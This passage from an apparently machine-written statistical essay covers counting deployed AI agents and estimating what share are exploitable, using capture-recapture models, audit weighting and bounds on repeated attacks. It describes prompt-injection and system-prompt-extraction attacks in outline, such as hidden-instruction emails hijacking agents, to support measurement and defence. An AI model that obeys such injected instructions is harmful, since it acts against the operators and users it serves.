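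log μᵢⱼₖ = a + b₁i + b₂j + b₃k + c₁₂ij + c₁₃ik + c₂₃jk + d·ijk

Here i, j and k are 1 if the agent is on the corresponding list and 0 if it isn't. The b terms reflect the sizes of the lists, and the c terms allow for dependence between each pair of lists. The last term, d, is the highest-order interaction, which lets the dependence between two lists differ according to whether an agent is on the third.

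The model has eight unknowns, but there are only seven counts to estimate them from. As *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (2019) sets out, the same shortfall of one occurs with any number of lists, so the analyst has to fix something in advance. The usual choice is d = 0, and the missing count is then

n₀₀₀ = (n₁₁₁ × n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀ × n₀₀₁) / (n₁₁₀ × n₁₀₁ × n₀₁₁)

Sun and colleagues apply this to people who inject drugs in Brussels. Between February and April 2019, a field survey, two treatment centres and a crisis shelter recorded 306 different people, 27 of whom were on all three lists. The survey alone had 89, the treatment centres alone 103 and the shelter alone 21. Another 24 were only in the survey and the treatment records, 29 only in the survey and the shelter's records, and 13 only in the treatment and shelter records. The formula gives

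n₀₀₀ = (27 × 89 × 103 × 21) / (24 × 29 × 13) ≈ 574

for a total of 880. The survey and the shelter on their own would have given 169 × 90 / 56, or 272, which is fewer than the 306 people already recorded. As with the MCP runs, an estimate below the number already seen is a sign of strong positive dependence.

Analysts often also drop some of the c terms to get a narrower interval. In Brussels, the estimate then ranges from 370 to 688, depending on which terms they drop. They usually choose using a score such as AIC or BIC, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, and both scores favour 688. However, these scores can only assess how well a model fits the seven known counts, and *On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies* (2023) explains that these counts contain no information about the dependence that determines N. In simulations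 by Sun and colleagues, 95% intervals from the model with the best BIC contained the true number at most about 80% of the time.

*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that no amount of data can test d = 0, because for any other value of d, some value of n₀₀₀ fits the seven known counts exactly as well. In the Brussels data, the estimated total is 880 if d = 0, about 520 if d = 1, and about 1,870 if d = −1. A longer survey would make the seven counts more precise but would not show which total is right.

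The assumption that there is no highest-order interaction has to come from knowledge of the lists, and its meaning depends on how many there are. With two lists, it means the lists are independent. With three, it means the odds ratio between lists 1 and 2 is the same for items on list 3 as for items not on it. With four, it means certain ratios of odds ratios are equal. It is hard to imagine what evidence about four directories of agents would support this. Adding lists therefore makes the model more flexible but the assumption harder to defend.

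Data on civilian deaths in the 1999 Kosovo war show how much an estimate can depend on what is assumed about the lists. Four lists contain 4,400 deaths in total. Assuming no highest-order interaction among the four gives an estimated total of 16,941. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer to assume that two of the lists, from the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch, are independent, because both organisations interviewed refugees in similar areas and neither tried to include or exclude the other's witnesses. Those lists have 1,528 and 685 deaths, with 108 on both, so the two-list formula gives 9,691. Allowing for moderate positive dependence raises this to 12,942. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues argue that researchers who can't justify any such assumption should not publish an estimate.

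If analysts can set limits on how strongly the lists depend on each other, they can publish a range instead of a single number or nothing. The Brussels lists are probably positively dependent, since the field survey started from people whom drug services had selected. If the odds ratio for each pair of lists is between 1 and 3, the 95% interval for the total is 429 to 561. If it can be as high as 10, the interval is 436 to 1,310. If it can also be as low as 1/10, the lower end falls to 306, the number of people already recorded.

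Analysts can also divide the population into groups and assume the lists are independent only within each group. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes this as the main alternative to assuming no highest-order interaction between the lists. For agents, analysts could make a separate estimate for each hosting platform and add the results. That would help if platforms differ in how visible their agents are, but the total would still miss any group that is on no list.

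### A test against a known total

Estimates of the number of agents are hard to check because nobody knows the true number. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture on a related problem where the true number was known. Agents' actions leave records in several logs, each of which can lose some. A separate ledger, which the estimator could not access, recorded every action. Theodoro ran five studies and fixed the methods and pass marks for each in advance.

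In the fifth study, software replayed recorded agent sessions, and each action could leave traces in three places: a log from the program making the calls, a log from the system receiving them, and the end state. The end state was whatever the session left behind in the environment, such as changed records and sent messages. During each run in the main part of the study, Theodoro shut down the relays that carried the two logs and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. Nobody deleted records on purpose, but on average 6.8% of a run's actions were missing from all three places.

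The estimator treated the two logs as one list and the end state as the other, and applied the two-list formula. It widened the 95% interval to allow for the loss of many records at once. The interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs (97%), which met the study's pass mark of 90%.

Theodoro planned 300 runs and excluded 23 for technical faults, mostly timing errors. Many happened when the laptop running the tests was asleep or low on battery. If all 23 count as failures, the result is 269 of 300, or 89.7%, which is too close to the pass mark to be conclusive. The exclusions probably did not inflate the method's success rate much, since 20 of the excluded runs had complete records and the interval was right in 19 of them.

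When the two logs were used as separate lists without the end state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. The runs had 316 to 353 actions, and the estimate was too low by 54 on average. Both logs lost records in the same outage, so their remaining records overlapped heavily, just as Padilla's runs overlapped on the servers their shared sources could reach. The end state also has gaps, because later actions can undo earlier ones, but an outage doesn't cause those gaps.

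The choice of lists mattered much more than the statistical method. A Chapman interval on the same two lists, without the widening, contained the true number in 250 of the 277 runs. In half of the runs, the odds ratio that would have made the two-list estimate exactly right was between 0.83 and 1.29. For the July scan, it was about 1,150.

In the other four studies, Theodoro started with complete logs and simulated the loss of records. This revealed several ways for the estimate to fail:

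- *Loss tied to the type of action.* Some actions leave no trace in the end state. When the logs lost those actions a tenth more often than others, the share of intervals containing the true number fell from about 95% to 65%. At a fifth more often, it fell to 18.7%. The intervals were barely wider than before, so nothing in the output gave a warning.
- *Inexact matching.* With exact identifiers, about 95% of intervals were right in both test environments. When the matching relied on what an action did, the figure was 89% in one environment and 40% in the other.
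- *Duplicates.* When a twentieth of the lines appeared twice in all three logs, only 9.4% of intervals were right.
- *Unrecorded routes.* Theodoro gave the agent a tool that ran many actions in one call, which the logs recorded as a single entry. Only 76% of intervals were right.

The 97% success rate does not apply to counting agents. Each run lasted about two minutes, so the population was closed, and software stamped identifiers on the log records. Only a small share of actions was missing from all the records, but most agents may be missing from every existing list. All the runs also came from one test system and reused the same 216 sessions.

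The same kinds of failure can occur with lists of agents. Just as loss can depend on the type of action, a public directory and an internet scan will both miss agents inside company networks more often than other agents. Like the tool that ran many actions in one call, a platform account can run fifty agents but appear in a list as one customer. Theodoro concludes that an analyst has to look for such problems in the design of the system because they cannot be detected from the estimate, and this advice also applies to lists of agents.

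### Which lists could work

Public registries are the easiest lists to get but the least useful to pair with one another. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that 99% of the servers in four registries were in public GitHub repositories. A server with public code may appear in all four, while one with private code will probably appear in none. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, collected 368,754 valid listings from 17 marketplaces and traced them to 124,267 projects, about three listings per project. It makes sense to merge registries like these into a single list and look elsewhere for a second.

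| Kind of list | How an agent gets on it | How the list identifies agents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public registry | Someone publishes or submits it | Name or code repository | Private agents |
| Network scan | It answers from the internet | Web or network address | Agents on laptops or behind firewalls |
| Company inventory | Staff register it | Internal name or owner | Agents that staff set up without telling anyone |
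| Billing records | Its operator pays for a hosted model | Customer account | Agents on self-hosted models |

A network scan can reasonably be paired with a registry if it doesn't get its addresses from registries. Padilla's scan and the November census both got some addresses from registries and others elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues relied on scanning services, which is closer to what the method needs. Some positive dependence would still remain, because a developer who advertises an agent also has a reason to make it reachable. Neither list would include an agent that works only inside a company.

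Company inventories and billing records could cover those agents, but none of the studies above had access to either. The two may depend on each other, for example if a company's purchasing department adds each agent to the inventory when it pays the bill. Agents in inventories may be less likely to appear in network scans, since a company careful enough to keep an inventory may also keep its agents off the public internet. A model provider's billing records and a network scan look like the most promising pair, because paying for a model has no obvious direct connection to being reachable from the internet. They may still be related, since hobbyists may be more likely than banks to run an exposed agent on a free model, which would not appear in billing records.

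A regulator with the power to inspect could get a better estimate than any of these pairs provides. It could choose companies at random, record every agent they run, and compare the result with an existing list. If each company has the same chance of selection and the inspectors find every agent, all company-run agents have the same capture probability, so the covariance is zero. The interval would be wider than if the same number of agents had been sampled independently, because agents from one company tend to be on the other list or missing from it together.

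Lists also contain agents that no longer exist. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports that only 76 of 179 server addresses from two registries (42%) accepted a connection. A dead entry counts towards n₁ but cannot match anything in a scan. If 42% were typical of registries, an estimate made from a registry and a scan would be about 2.4 times too high unless the analyst removed the dead entries first.

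Duplicates have a similar effect. Suppose every agent is in a registry twice, under an old name and a new one, and only the new name matches the other list. Then n₁ doubles while m stays the same, so the estimate doubles. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 1,118 servers by hand after removing duplicates by network address and port, and still found 387 that were redundant. These included several copies of one deployment and servers listed under both a domain name and a numerical address.

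Renaming can also hide a match. If a tenth of the 271 matches between Padilla's last two runs had gone unnoticed, the estimate would have been 563 instead of 507. Matching is much harder between different kinds of list. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) could match only 3,854 of 19,388 MCP servers to download records from two package registries. Many of the unmatched servers may never have had a download record, because people can use a remote server without downloading anything. Reading the matches as a 20% overlap would still imply that there are five times as many servers as the download records cover.

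*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) compares several features of each entry, because marketplaces describe the same server in different ways. That may work for published software, but lists of deployed agents can also count different things. If 500 companies each run their own copy of one open-source agent, a registry has one entry, a scan may find 200 addresses, and billing records may show 450 accounts. Tang and colleagues merged listings that shared a repository, which is the right way to count projects but would reduce those 500 agents to one. An analyst has to decide what counts as one agent, such as one operator's deployment for one purpose, and convert every list to that unit before counting overlap.

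## Which agents get tested, and how to correct for it

Calculating E = N × P requires the prevalence P as well as an estimate of N. P comes from audits, which measure it only among agents that somebody chose to test. If auditors are more or less likely to choose exploitable agents than safe ones, their percentage will be wrong for the target population, and testing more agents chosen in the same way will not correct it.

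### Sampling with known chances

Survey statisticians avoid this problem by choosing at random. In a probability sample, every item in the sampling frame has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The chances don't have to be equal, so an auditor can divide the frame into groups called strata, test a larger share of some strata than of others, and correct for the imbalance afterwards.

The standard correction is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which weights each tested agent by one over its chance of selection. An agent that had a 1 in 72 chance counts as 72 agents. Write π for the chance of selection, and let e be 1 for an exploitable agent and 0 for any other, as before. The estimated number of exploitable agents in the frame is then

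Σ e / π

added up over the tested agents.

The invented directory in the first section had 4,000 agents. An auditor tested 100 of them and broke 30. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 are popular, and the auditor drew 50 at random from the popular ones and 50 at random from the rest.

| Stratum | Listed | Tested | Broken | Weight | Estimated exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 400 | 50 | 6 | 8 | 48 |
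| Other | 3,600 | 50 | 24 | 72 | 1,728 |
| Total | 4,000 | 100 | 30 | | 1,776 |

The estimate is 1,776 exploitable agents (95% interval about 1,280 to 2,280), or 44% of the directory, although the auditor broke only 30% of the agents tested. The raw percentage is too low because half the tests went to the popular tenth of the directory, which in this example is better defended. Testing 10 popular agents and 90 others would have cut the margin of error from about 500 to about 380 but shown little about the popular ones.

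An auditor can also make each agent's chance of selection proportional to w, its number of users. Every tested agent that breaks then adds the same amount to the estimate of the weighted total Σ w·e, so the plain percentage of tested agents that break estimates the share of all use that goes through exploitable agents. An audit of the 50 most popular apps doesn't achieve this, because every other app has no chance of selection.

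Weighting can't correct for agents that had no chance of being tested. The example also had 6,000 agents that weren't on any list, and any number of them could be exploitable. Even if the estimate for the directory is exactly right, E could be anywhere from 1,776 to 7,776.

Researchers have recently begun to recommend probability sampling for AI systems. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) proposes stratified random samples for testing AI products. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) recommends probability samples for AI evaluation generally, and cites comparisons in which elaborate methods of picking benchmark questions did not consistently beat a random subset.

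*Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) proposes choosing "representative" test scenarios for agents by a score that rewards coverage, risk and variety and penalises redundancy. Scenarios chosen that way may well expose more failures, but testers can't reliably estimate the failure rate in use from them unless they also know how likely each scenario was to be chosen.

### How agents come to be audited

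Audits most often choose apps by popularity. Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested the most popular apps on four platforms, and *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) did the same on OpenAI's GPT Store. That paper reports a success rate above 80% for extracting hidden instructions, but this doesn't show whether obscure apps are more or less vulnerable.

The evidence on MCP servers is better. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry for risky patterns and ranked the servers by GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. The scanner reported a high-severity pattern in 7.5% of the most popular tenth, compared with 11.1% of all servers. An audit limited to that tenth would have understated the overall rate by about a third. These are code patterns rather than working exploits, and Kraishan estimates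 that removing false alarms would lower the 11.1% to about 7.6%.

The rate peaks at 18.6% in the second-lowest tenth by popularity, rather than falling steadily as popularity rises. The 7,156 servers with no stars are enough to fill the four lowest tenths, so servers in the second-lowest tenth are no more popular than those in the lowest. This casts doubt on Kraishan's suggestion that servers in the second-lowest tenth may have enough visibility to attract users but not reviewers.

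Testing only publicly accessible servers can overstate how common a weakness is. Padilla tested only servers that required no login, and 380 of the 414 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Zhou and colleagues, who checked only how servers handle authentication, found that about 70% of 7,973 servers lacked it. The two groups of servers differ in other ways too, but we would expect a higher percentage from an audit that can only get into open servers.

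Slow audits also over-represent agents that stay online. Of the 464 servers in Padilla's third run, 42% were offline three days later, compared with only 9 of the 41 rated critical. Critical servers therefore rose from 8.8% of the original list to 11.8% of the servers still online. An auditor who listed the servers and tested them three days later would have found a critical rate a third higher.

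Ease of automation can distort an audit even more. Zhou and colleagues started with 2,428 servers that do use OAuth. They kept the 1,118 that advertised dynamic client registration, a feature that lets new software sign itself up, because registering by hand with each server would have taken too long. After removing duplicates, invalid cases and servers they could not get into, they tested 119. All 119 had at least one flaw, and 96.6% had a flaw in dynamic client registration. Servers without that feature can't have such a flaw, so the 96.6% cannot apply to OAuth servers in general.

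Some auditors test only where the operator consents. In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programmes, launched legal protections for good-faith AI testing. Organisations that adopt them agree not to take legal action against such research, but only for AI systems they own or control. Operators who sign up probably take more care than those who don't, so prevalence among them would underestimate prevalence across all operators. Some may instead invite testers because they already suspect a problem, which would push the estimate up. None of the audits described here compares operators who consent with operators who refuse.

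Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Hunters usually don't report the agents that resisted their attacks, so their reports don't show how many agents were tested. A company with a bounty may also have fixed more flaws than one without. Some programmes exclude the relevant attacks, so these could be missing from a company's bounty records. When Yang and colleagues reported leaked system prompts, Alibaba and Baidu treated them as medium-severity vulnerabilities and paid some bounties. OpenAI's public policy, however, is that safety problems in models are a poor fit for bug bounties, since they are not separate bugs with a direct fix.

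Testing agents because they look suspicious normally makes the exploitable percentage too high. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) started with 31,494 apps that its researchers suspected of malicious intent. They searched these for 232 keywords linked to malicious behaviour, tested the matches and confirmed that 616 apps could carry it out. The 616 is a useful minimum count. Dividing it by 31,494 gives 2%, but this isn't the rate among all apps, because the denominator contains only suspects. It isn't the rate among suspects either, because the researchers tested only the keyword matches.

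Auditors can have good evidence for suspecting some agents more than others. Liu and colleagues found that skills bundled with scripts had 2.12 times the odds of a risky pattern. Kraishan found 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity pattern in servers whose registry entries had changed while their identifiers stayed the same. An auditor who tests the suspicious agents first will find more flaws per test but will overstate prevalence. It is better to stratify by these features, testing a larger share of the suspicious agents and giving each a smaller weight in the estimate.

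Almost every sampling frame leaves out private company agents. Padilla excluded servers that run locally, which may be most MCP deployments, and company access controls stopped Zhou and colleagues from testing 316 of the OAuth servers in their study. It isn't clear whether private agents are more or less exploitable than public ones. A firewall blocks attackers from connecting directly, but an email with hidden instructions can still reach an agent that reads the company's mail. Operators may also skip other protections because they rely on the firewall. Zhou and colleagues found one internal server that was on the public internet by mistake. It had no authentication, and anyone could query more than 5,000 customer records. One case isn't enough to estimate a rate, but a public scan would have missed this server if its owner had configured the network correctly.

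### How much selection can matter

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for the error that selection causes:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error is the share of tested agents that are exploitable minus P, the share of all agents that are. The share of all agents that auditors tested is f. The standard deviation of the outcome is σ, which for a yes-or-no outcome equals √(P(1 − P)) and is at most 0.5. The correlation across all agents between being tested and being exploitable is ρ. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for every sample, however the auditor chose it.

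In a simple random sample, ρ is zero on average and typically about 1/√N in size. As the population grows, ρ shrinks just fast enough to cancel the effect of testing a smaller share. Other ways of choosing agents don't guarantee this.

Suppose that 1,200 apps, the number Yang and colleagues tested, have to stand for a population of 3.2 million. Suppose also that half the population is exploitable, so σ is 0.5, and that ρ is 0.005. Then f is 0.000375, the square root is 51.6, and

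error = 0.005 × 51.6 × 0.5 = 0.129

or about 13 percentage points. A random sample of 15 apps would have a typical error of the same size, since 0.5 / √15 is also 0.129. The usual 95% margin for 1,200 tests is just under 3 points and would give no hint of the problem.

The 0.005 comes from Meng's study of the 2016 US presidential election, in which Trump's supporters were slightly less likely than other voters to report their preference in a large survey. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Meng could calculate the correlation because he had the election results. Auditors can't calculate it from audit data alone, because it also depends on the agents that nobody tested.

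How much selection a correlation of 0.005 implies depends on f, the fraction of the population sampled. If the population is evenly divided, in a 1% sample it means that members of one group are about 1.1 times as likely to be sampled as members of the other. With 1,200 apps tested out of 3.2 million, it means that auditors were about 1.7 times as likely to test an exploitable app as a safe one. The correlation in that case could be at most 0.019, and only if every tested app were exploitable. Using the polling figure for audits therefore assumes much stronger selection than in the polls, though a ratio of 1.7 is still quite plausible for auditors who look for weak agents.

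For audits, it is easier to work with this ratio directly. Call it r. If the audit found a share p to be exploitable, the share in the population is

P = p / (p + r(1 − p))

Some results for an audit that broke 30% of its agents and one that broke 89%:

| Audit result | r = 1/3 | r = 1/2 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | 46% | 30% | 18% | 13% |
| 89% | 96% | 94% | 89% | 80% | 73% |

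This formula doesn't include the number of agents tested or the size of the population, so with a fixed r the bias stays the same as the audit grows. Kawano and colleagues demonstrated this with PRISM, a dataset in which people rated every response they got from language models. They repeatedly drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others. As the samples grew, the average satisfaction score stayed biased, and the 95% intervals narrowed around the wrong value and missed the true average far more than 5% of the time.

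Meng's formula deals only with selection. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to a paper that applied the formula to vaccination surveys, objects that the formula ignores other sources of survey error. In an audit, the main other source is incorrect test results.

### Repairing a sample that was not random

*Post-stratification* is the simplest repair. After the audit, the auditor sorts the tested agents into groups, finds the exploitable share in each, and averages these using each group's share of the population:

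P = Σ (group's share of population × exploitable share in group)

Kraishan's data show how much the mix of servers tested can change the estimate. The scanner found high-severity patterns in 44.2% of servers that use an outdated connection method called SSE, 12.3% of those that use its replacement, and 9.3% of those with no remote connection. An auditor who tested equal numbers of each would report about 22%. Only 2% of the servers use SSE, and weighting the three groups by their actual sizes corrects the estimate to 11%.

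Yang and colleagues tested the same number of apps on each platform, regardless of its size. By the same calculation, weighting the platforms by size would give an overall leak rate between 81% and 93.5%, the lowest and highest rates for any single platform, provided that the tested apps on each platform are like the untested ones there.

Post-stratification depends on that assumption, and public information about agents may be too limited to support it. Kraishan tried to predict high-severity findings from a server's stars, code size, age, maintenance, archive status and licence. The model's pseudo-R², a measure of fit on which 0 means no predictive value, was only 0.05. Servers that match on all six features can still differ in security, and auditors may have chosen which ones to test for reasons those features don't capture.

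*Inverse-probability weighting* applies the Horvitz-Thompson formula to a non-random sample. The auditor compares the tested agents with the rest of the frame, estimates each agent's chance of having been tested from features such as popularity and platform, and weights each tested agent by one over that estimate. This works if the features include everything that affects both selection and exploitability, and if every agent had some chance of being tested. The first condition fails if a tip-off that isn't in the data led to a test, and the second fails for private agents, which the auditor had no chance of testing. Very small chances also let one test swing the result, because an agent with an estimated chance of 1 in 10,000 counts as much as a hundred agents with a chance of 1 in 100.

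*Multilevel regression with post-stratification*, which pollsters often use, helps when there are many groups and few tests in each. A model predicts the exploitable share in every combination of, say, platform, underlying language model and type of tool. The auditor then averages the predictions using the number of agents in each combination. Where a group has few tests, the model pulls its result towards what similar groups suggest. Kawano and colleagues give a standard formula for a pull of this kind:

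estimate = γ × (group's own result) + (1 − γ) × (model's prediction), with γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here σ² is the variance of the groups' true rates around the model's predictions, and d is the sampling variance of the group's own result. Suppose the model predicts 40% for a group, true rates typically differ from predictions by 10 points, and the auditor broke three of the four agents tested. Then γ is about 0.18 and the estimate is 46%. If the auditor had broken 75 of 100 agents, γ would be 0.84 and the estimate 69%.

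The model makes better use of scarce tests, but it still assumes that tested and untested agents in the same group are alike. It also needs a count of agents for each combination, and a platform may publish its total number of apps but not how many use each language model.

Polling gives some reason for caution about all three repairs. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examined a 2024 US election poll whose organisers matched respondents to the population on known characteristics. Among people who voted, the correlation between responding and supporting Trump was still about −0.003, compared with −0.0045 in Meng's 2016 data. Pollsters also know far more about voters than anyone knows about deployed agents.

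*A small random sample* can correct a large convenient one without assuming that tested and untested agents are alike. The auditor uses the convenient audit to train a program that predicts whether an agent is exploitable, and runs it on the whole frame. The auditor then attacks a small random sample and measures how far the predictions are off. If g is the prediction for an agent, 1 or 0, the estimate is

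P = (average of g over the frame) + (average of e − g over the random sample)

Kawano and colleagues explain that machine-learning researchers call this prediction-powered inference, and that it is equivalent to the difference estimator of survey statistics.

Suppose the program flags 25% of 10,000 agents as exploitable. The auditor attacks 200 agents chosen at random and finds that 68 are exploitable. The program had flagged 52 of the 200. It was right about 44 of those 52, and it missed the other 24 exploitable agents. Its count is therefore 16 too low, or 8% of the sample, so the corrected estimate is 25% plus 8%, or 33%. The 95% margin of error is 5.4 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for the random sample alone. Random sampling alone would need about 90 more tests to reach the same margin.

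The predictions can be badly biased without biasing the estimate, because the random sample measures their average error. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise. A refinement multiplies the predictions by a slope estimated from the data, which falls towards zero if they are useless. But if the sample used for the correction isn't random, the measured average error will be wrong, and Kawano and colleagues note that the method then fails to remove the bias. Even a modest random sample is worth having for auditors with a limited budget, because a hundred random tests have a typical error of at most 5 points, compared with 13 for the 1,200 tests in the worked case above.

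### Refusals, closed doors and worst-case bounds

Even in a random sample, the auditor will be unable to test some agents because their operators refuse, they are behind a login, or they are offline. Leaving these missing results out of the calculation assumes that the untested agents would have failed as often as the tested ones.

Testers also face legal and practical risks. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would no longer bring criminal charges for good-faith security research under the country's main hacking law (CyberScoop), but companies can still close testers' accounts. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies implicitly threaten to ban independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that testers who follow disclosed rules be protected from lawsuits and account suspensions.

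An auditor may need permission from several companies to test one agent, because an agent can combine one firm's application with another firm's language model and a third firm's MCP server. HackerOne's protections cover only what the adopting organisation owns or controls. Agents with many outside connections could therefore be missing from audits more often than simple ones, and they also give an attacker more ways in.

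The economist Charles Manski developed a way to handle missing results without guessing at them. The lower bound counts every untested agent as safe, and the upper bound counts every one as exploitable. If auditors tested a share t of the agents and found a share p of those exploitable, then

t × p ≤ P ≤ t × p + (1 − t)

The width of the range is 1 − t, the share that nobody tested.

Padilla audited 414 of the 640 confirmed MCP servers and warns that the other 226 may differ, writing that "we cannot bound this selection bias". However, the share without OAuth can be bounded for the 640 confirmed servers. Of the audited servers, 380 lack OAuth, so the share is between 59% (380 / 640), if all 226 unaudited servers have it, and 95% (606 / 640), if none do.

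A server can lack an OAuth login without being exploitable. Zhou and colleagues found that 29% of their servers used a fixed token or key instead, and most of the fully open servers they looked into were tests or demonstrations that didn't appear to hold sensitive data. The range of 59% to 95% concerns only OAuth login. Estimating a range for exploitability would require testing each audited server against a stated attacker.

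Assumptions can narrow the range if there is reason to believe them. Many of the 226 servers may have rejected the probes because they have access controls. If, as a group, they lack OAuth no more often than the audited servers do, the upper bound falls from 95% to 92% and the lower bound doesn't change.

The same method shows how little some striking results establish:

- Zhou and colleagues found flaws in all 119 of the OAuth servers they tested. Without duplicates and invalid cases, there were 699 candidates, so the share with a flaw is between 17% and 100%.
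- Kraishan's scanner reported high-severity patterns in 1,599 of 14,353 servers, but the registry has 21,643. Had it scanned the code of all of them, it would have reported between 7% and 41%.
- *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes attempts to extract a planted secret from all 363 language models in a catalogue. Of these, 296 revealed it, 50 were still pending and 17 had been discarded. The range is 82% to 100%, and more attempts can only raise the lower end, because the audit never declares a model safe.

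Worst-case bounds are much less useful for agents that auditors never tried to test. If Padilla's servers belong to a population of 21,000, the share without OAuth is between 2% and 99.8%. For 1,200 apps out of 3.2 million, the range is almost 0% to 100%. The bounds are most useful when auditors draw a random sample and get results for most of it.

Suppose a regulator draws 200 agents at random, the operators of 150 allow a test, and 60 of those 150 prove exploitable. Leaving out the refusals gives an estimate of 40%. The worst-case range, which assumes that either none or all of the 50 untested agents are exploitable, is 30% to 55%, or about 24% to 62% with sampling error included. A larger sample with the same refusal rate would reduce the sampling error but leave the 25-point gap between 30% and 55%.

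If the regulator has legal power to inspect, it can account for the 50 agents whose operators refused without testing them all. It can draw 25 of them at random, require tests of those, and count each one twice. If 15 prove exploitable, they stand for 30, and the estimate for the whole sample is 90 / 200, or 45%. Each of the 25 drawn agents that still goes untested widens the range by one percentage point.

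## What a test of one agent shows when its outputs are random

The regulator in that example assumed that repeating a test would give the same result. If the inspectors had run the same tests again the next day, they would probably have broken a slightly different set of agents. A language model usually picks each word or part of a word at random, with some options more likely than others. An agent can therefore resist an attack once and obey the identical attack an hour later, with nothing changed in between.

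### Repeating an attack

Let p be the attempt success probability, the chance that a single attempt works. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.02, fifty attempts have a 64% chance of including a success.

The attempts aren't always independent. Some operators set the model to pick the most likely word every time, so repeating an attack rarely changes the result. Attackers will succeed more often than the formula predicts if they learn from each failure, and less often if their failures alert the operator.

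The chance p that an attempt succeeds can be above zero even if fifty attempts in a row fail. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which fifty straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^50 = 0.05 gives p = 0.058. When a larger number of attempts, k, all fail, the limit is about 3 / k.

This limit applies only to attacks like the ones the auditor tried. Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, and warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through. If the 6,000 attempts were independent draws from one pool of attacks, the success rate for that pool is probably below 0.05%, but a better attacker would be drawing from a different pool.

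Some auditors count only attacks that work reliably. Suppose they require at least seven successes in ten attempts. An attack that succeeds on each attempt with probability p = 0.3 works at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time, but it meets this requirement only about 1% of the time. Such a rule made sense in Yang and colleagues' audit of leaked system prompts, where consistent replies helped to rule out invented ones. But an auditor who used it to test exploitability would clear agents that an attacker with ten tries could almost always break.

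### Agents that differ

Across a population of agents p varies, and the number an attacker can break depends on that variation as well as on the average. With random outputs, each agent has some chance of falling within k attempts, so e becomes that chance instead of 0 or 1. The prevalence at budget k is then

P(k) = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all agents

and N × P(k) is the number of agents that an attacker who makes k attempts on each should expect to break.

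A convenient way to describe the variation is the Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and mean α / (α + β). If p follows a Beta distribution, the share of agents that survive k attempts is

(β / (α + β)) × ((β + 1) / (α + β + 1)) × … × ((β + k − 1) / (α + β + k − 1))

Here are three invented populations, all with an average p of 0.1:

| Attempts on each agent | Every agent has p = 0.1 | p follows Beta(0.5, 4.5) | A tenth have p = 1, the rest p = 0 |
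|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 80% | 10% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 93% | 10% |

An audit that makes one attempt per agent can't distinguish these populations. In the Beta population, 23% of agents have a p below 0.01, and most of them survive a short audit. Of the agents that survive 50 attempts, 77% would be exploited if the attacker continued to 1,000. Prevalence therefore depends on the number of attempts the attacker makes.

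The outer columns are the extremes. For any population with average p̄,

p̄ ≤ P(k) ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^k

Many published results give only an average success rate. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports an average of 3.77% per attempt for indirect injections against the model GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, ten attempts per target could break anywhere from 3.8% to 32% of the targets. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic gave injection results by number of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score and Google published no injection benchmark.

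The average p is enough to estimate how many agents some attacks will hijack. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on how it tested the model, Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the average p is 0.02, the email should hijack about 20 of the thousand agents reading those inboxes, however p varies between them.

Auditors who log every attempt can estimate the curve up to their own budget without assuming a Beta or any other distribution. If c of the n attempts on an agent worked, the estimated chance that k attempts would include a success is

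1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the log include at least one success. For an agent that broke in two of ten attempts, the estimate for five attempts is 78%. Averaging over agents gives P(k) for any k up to n.

An auditor with a fixed number of attempts has to choose between testing more agents and making more attempts on each. Making ten attempts on each of 100 agents gives the curve up to ten attempts, but it estimates the average p less precisely than making one attempt on each of 1,000 agents, because attempts on the same agent tend to have similar results. In the Beta population the design effect is 2.5, so the estimate is only as precise as one from single attempts on 400 agents.

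### Results by number of attempts

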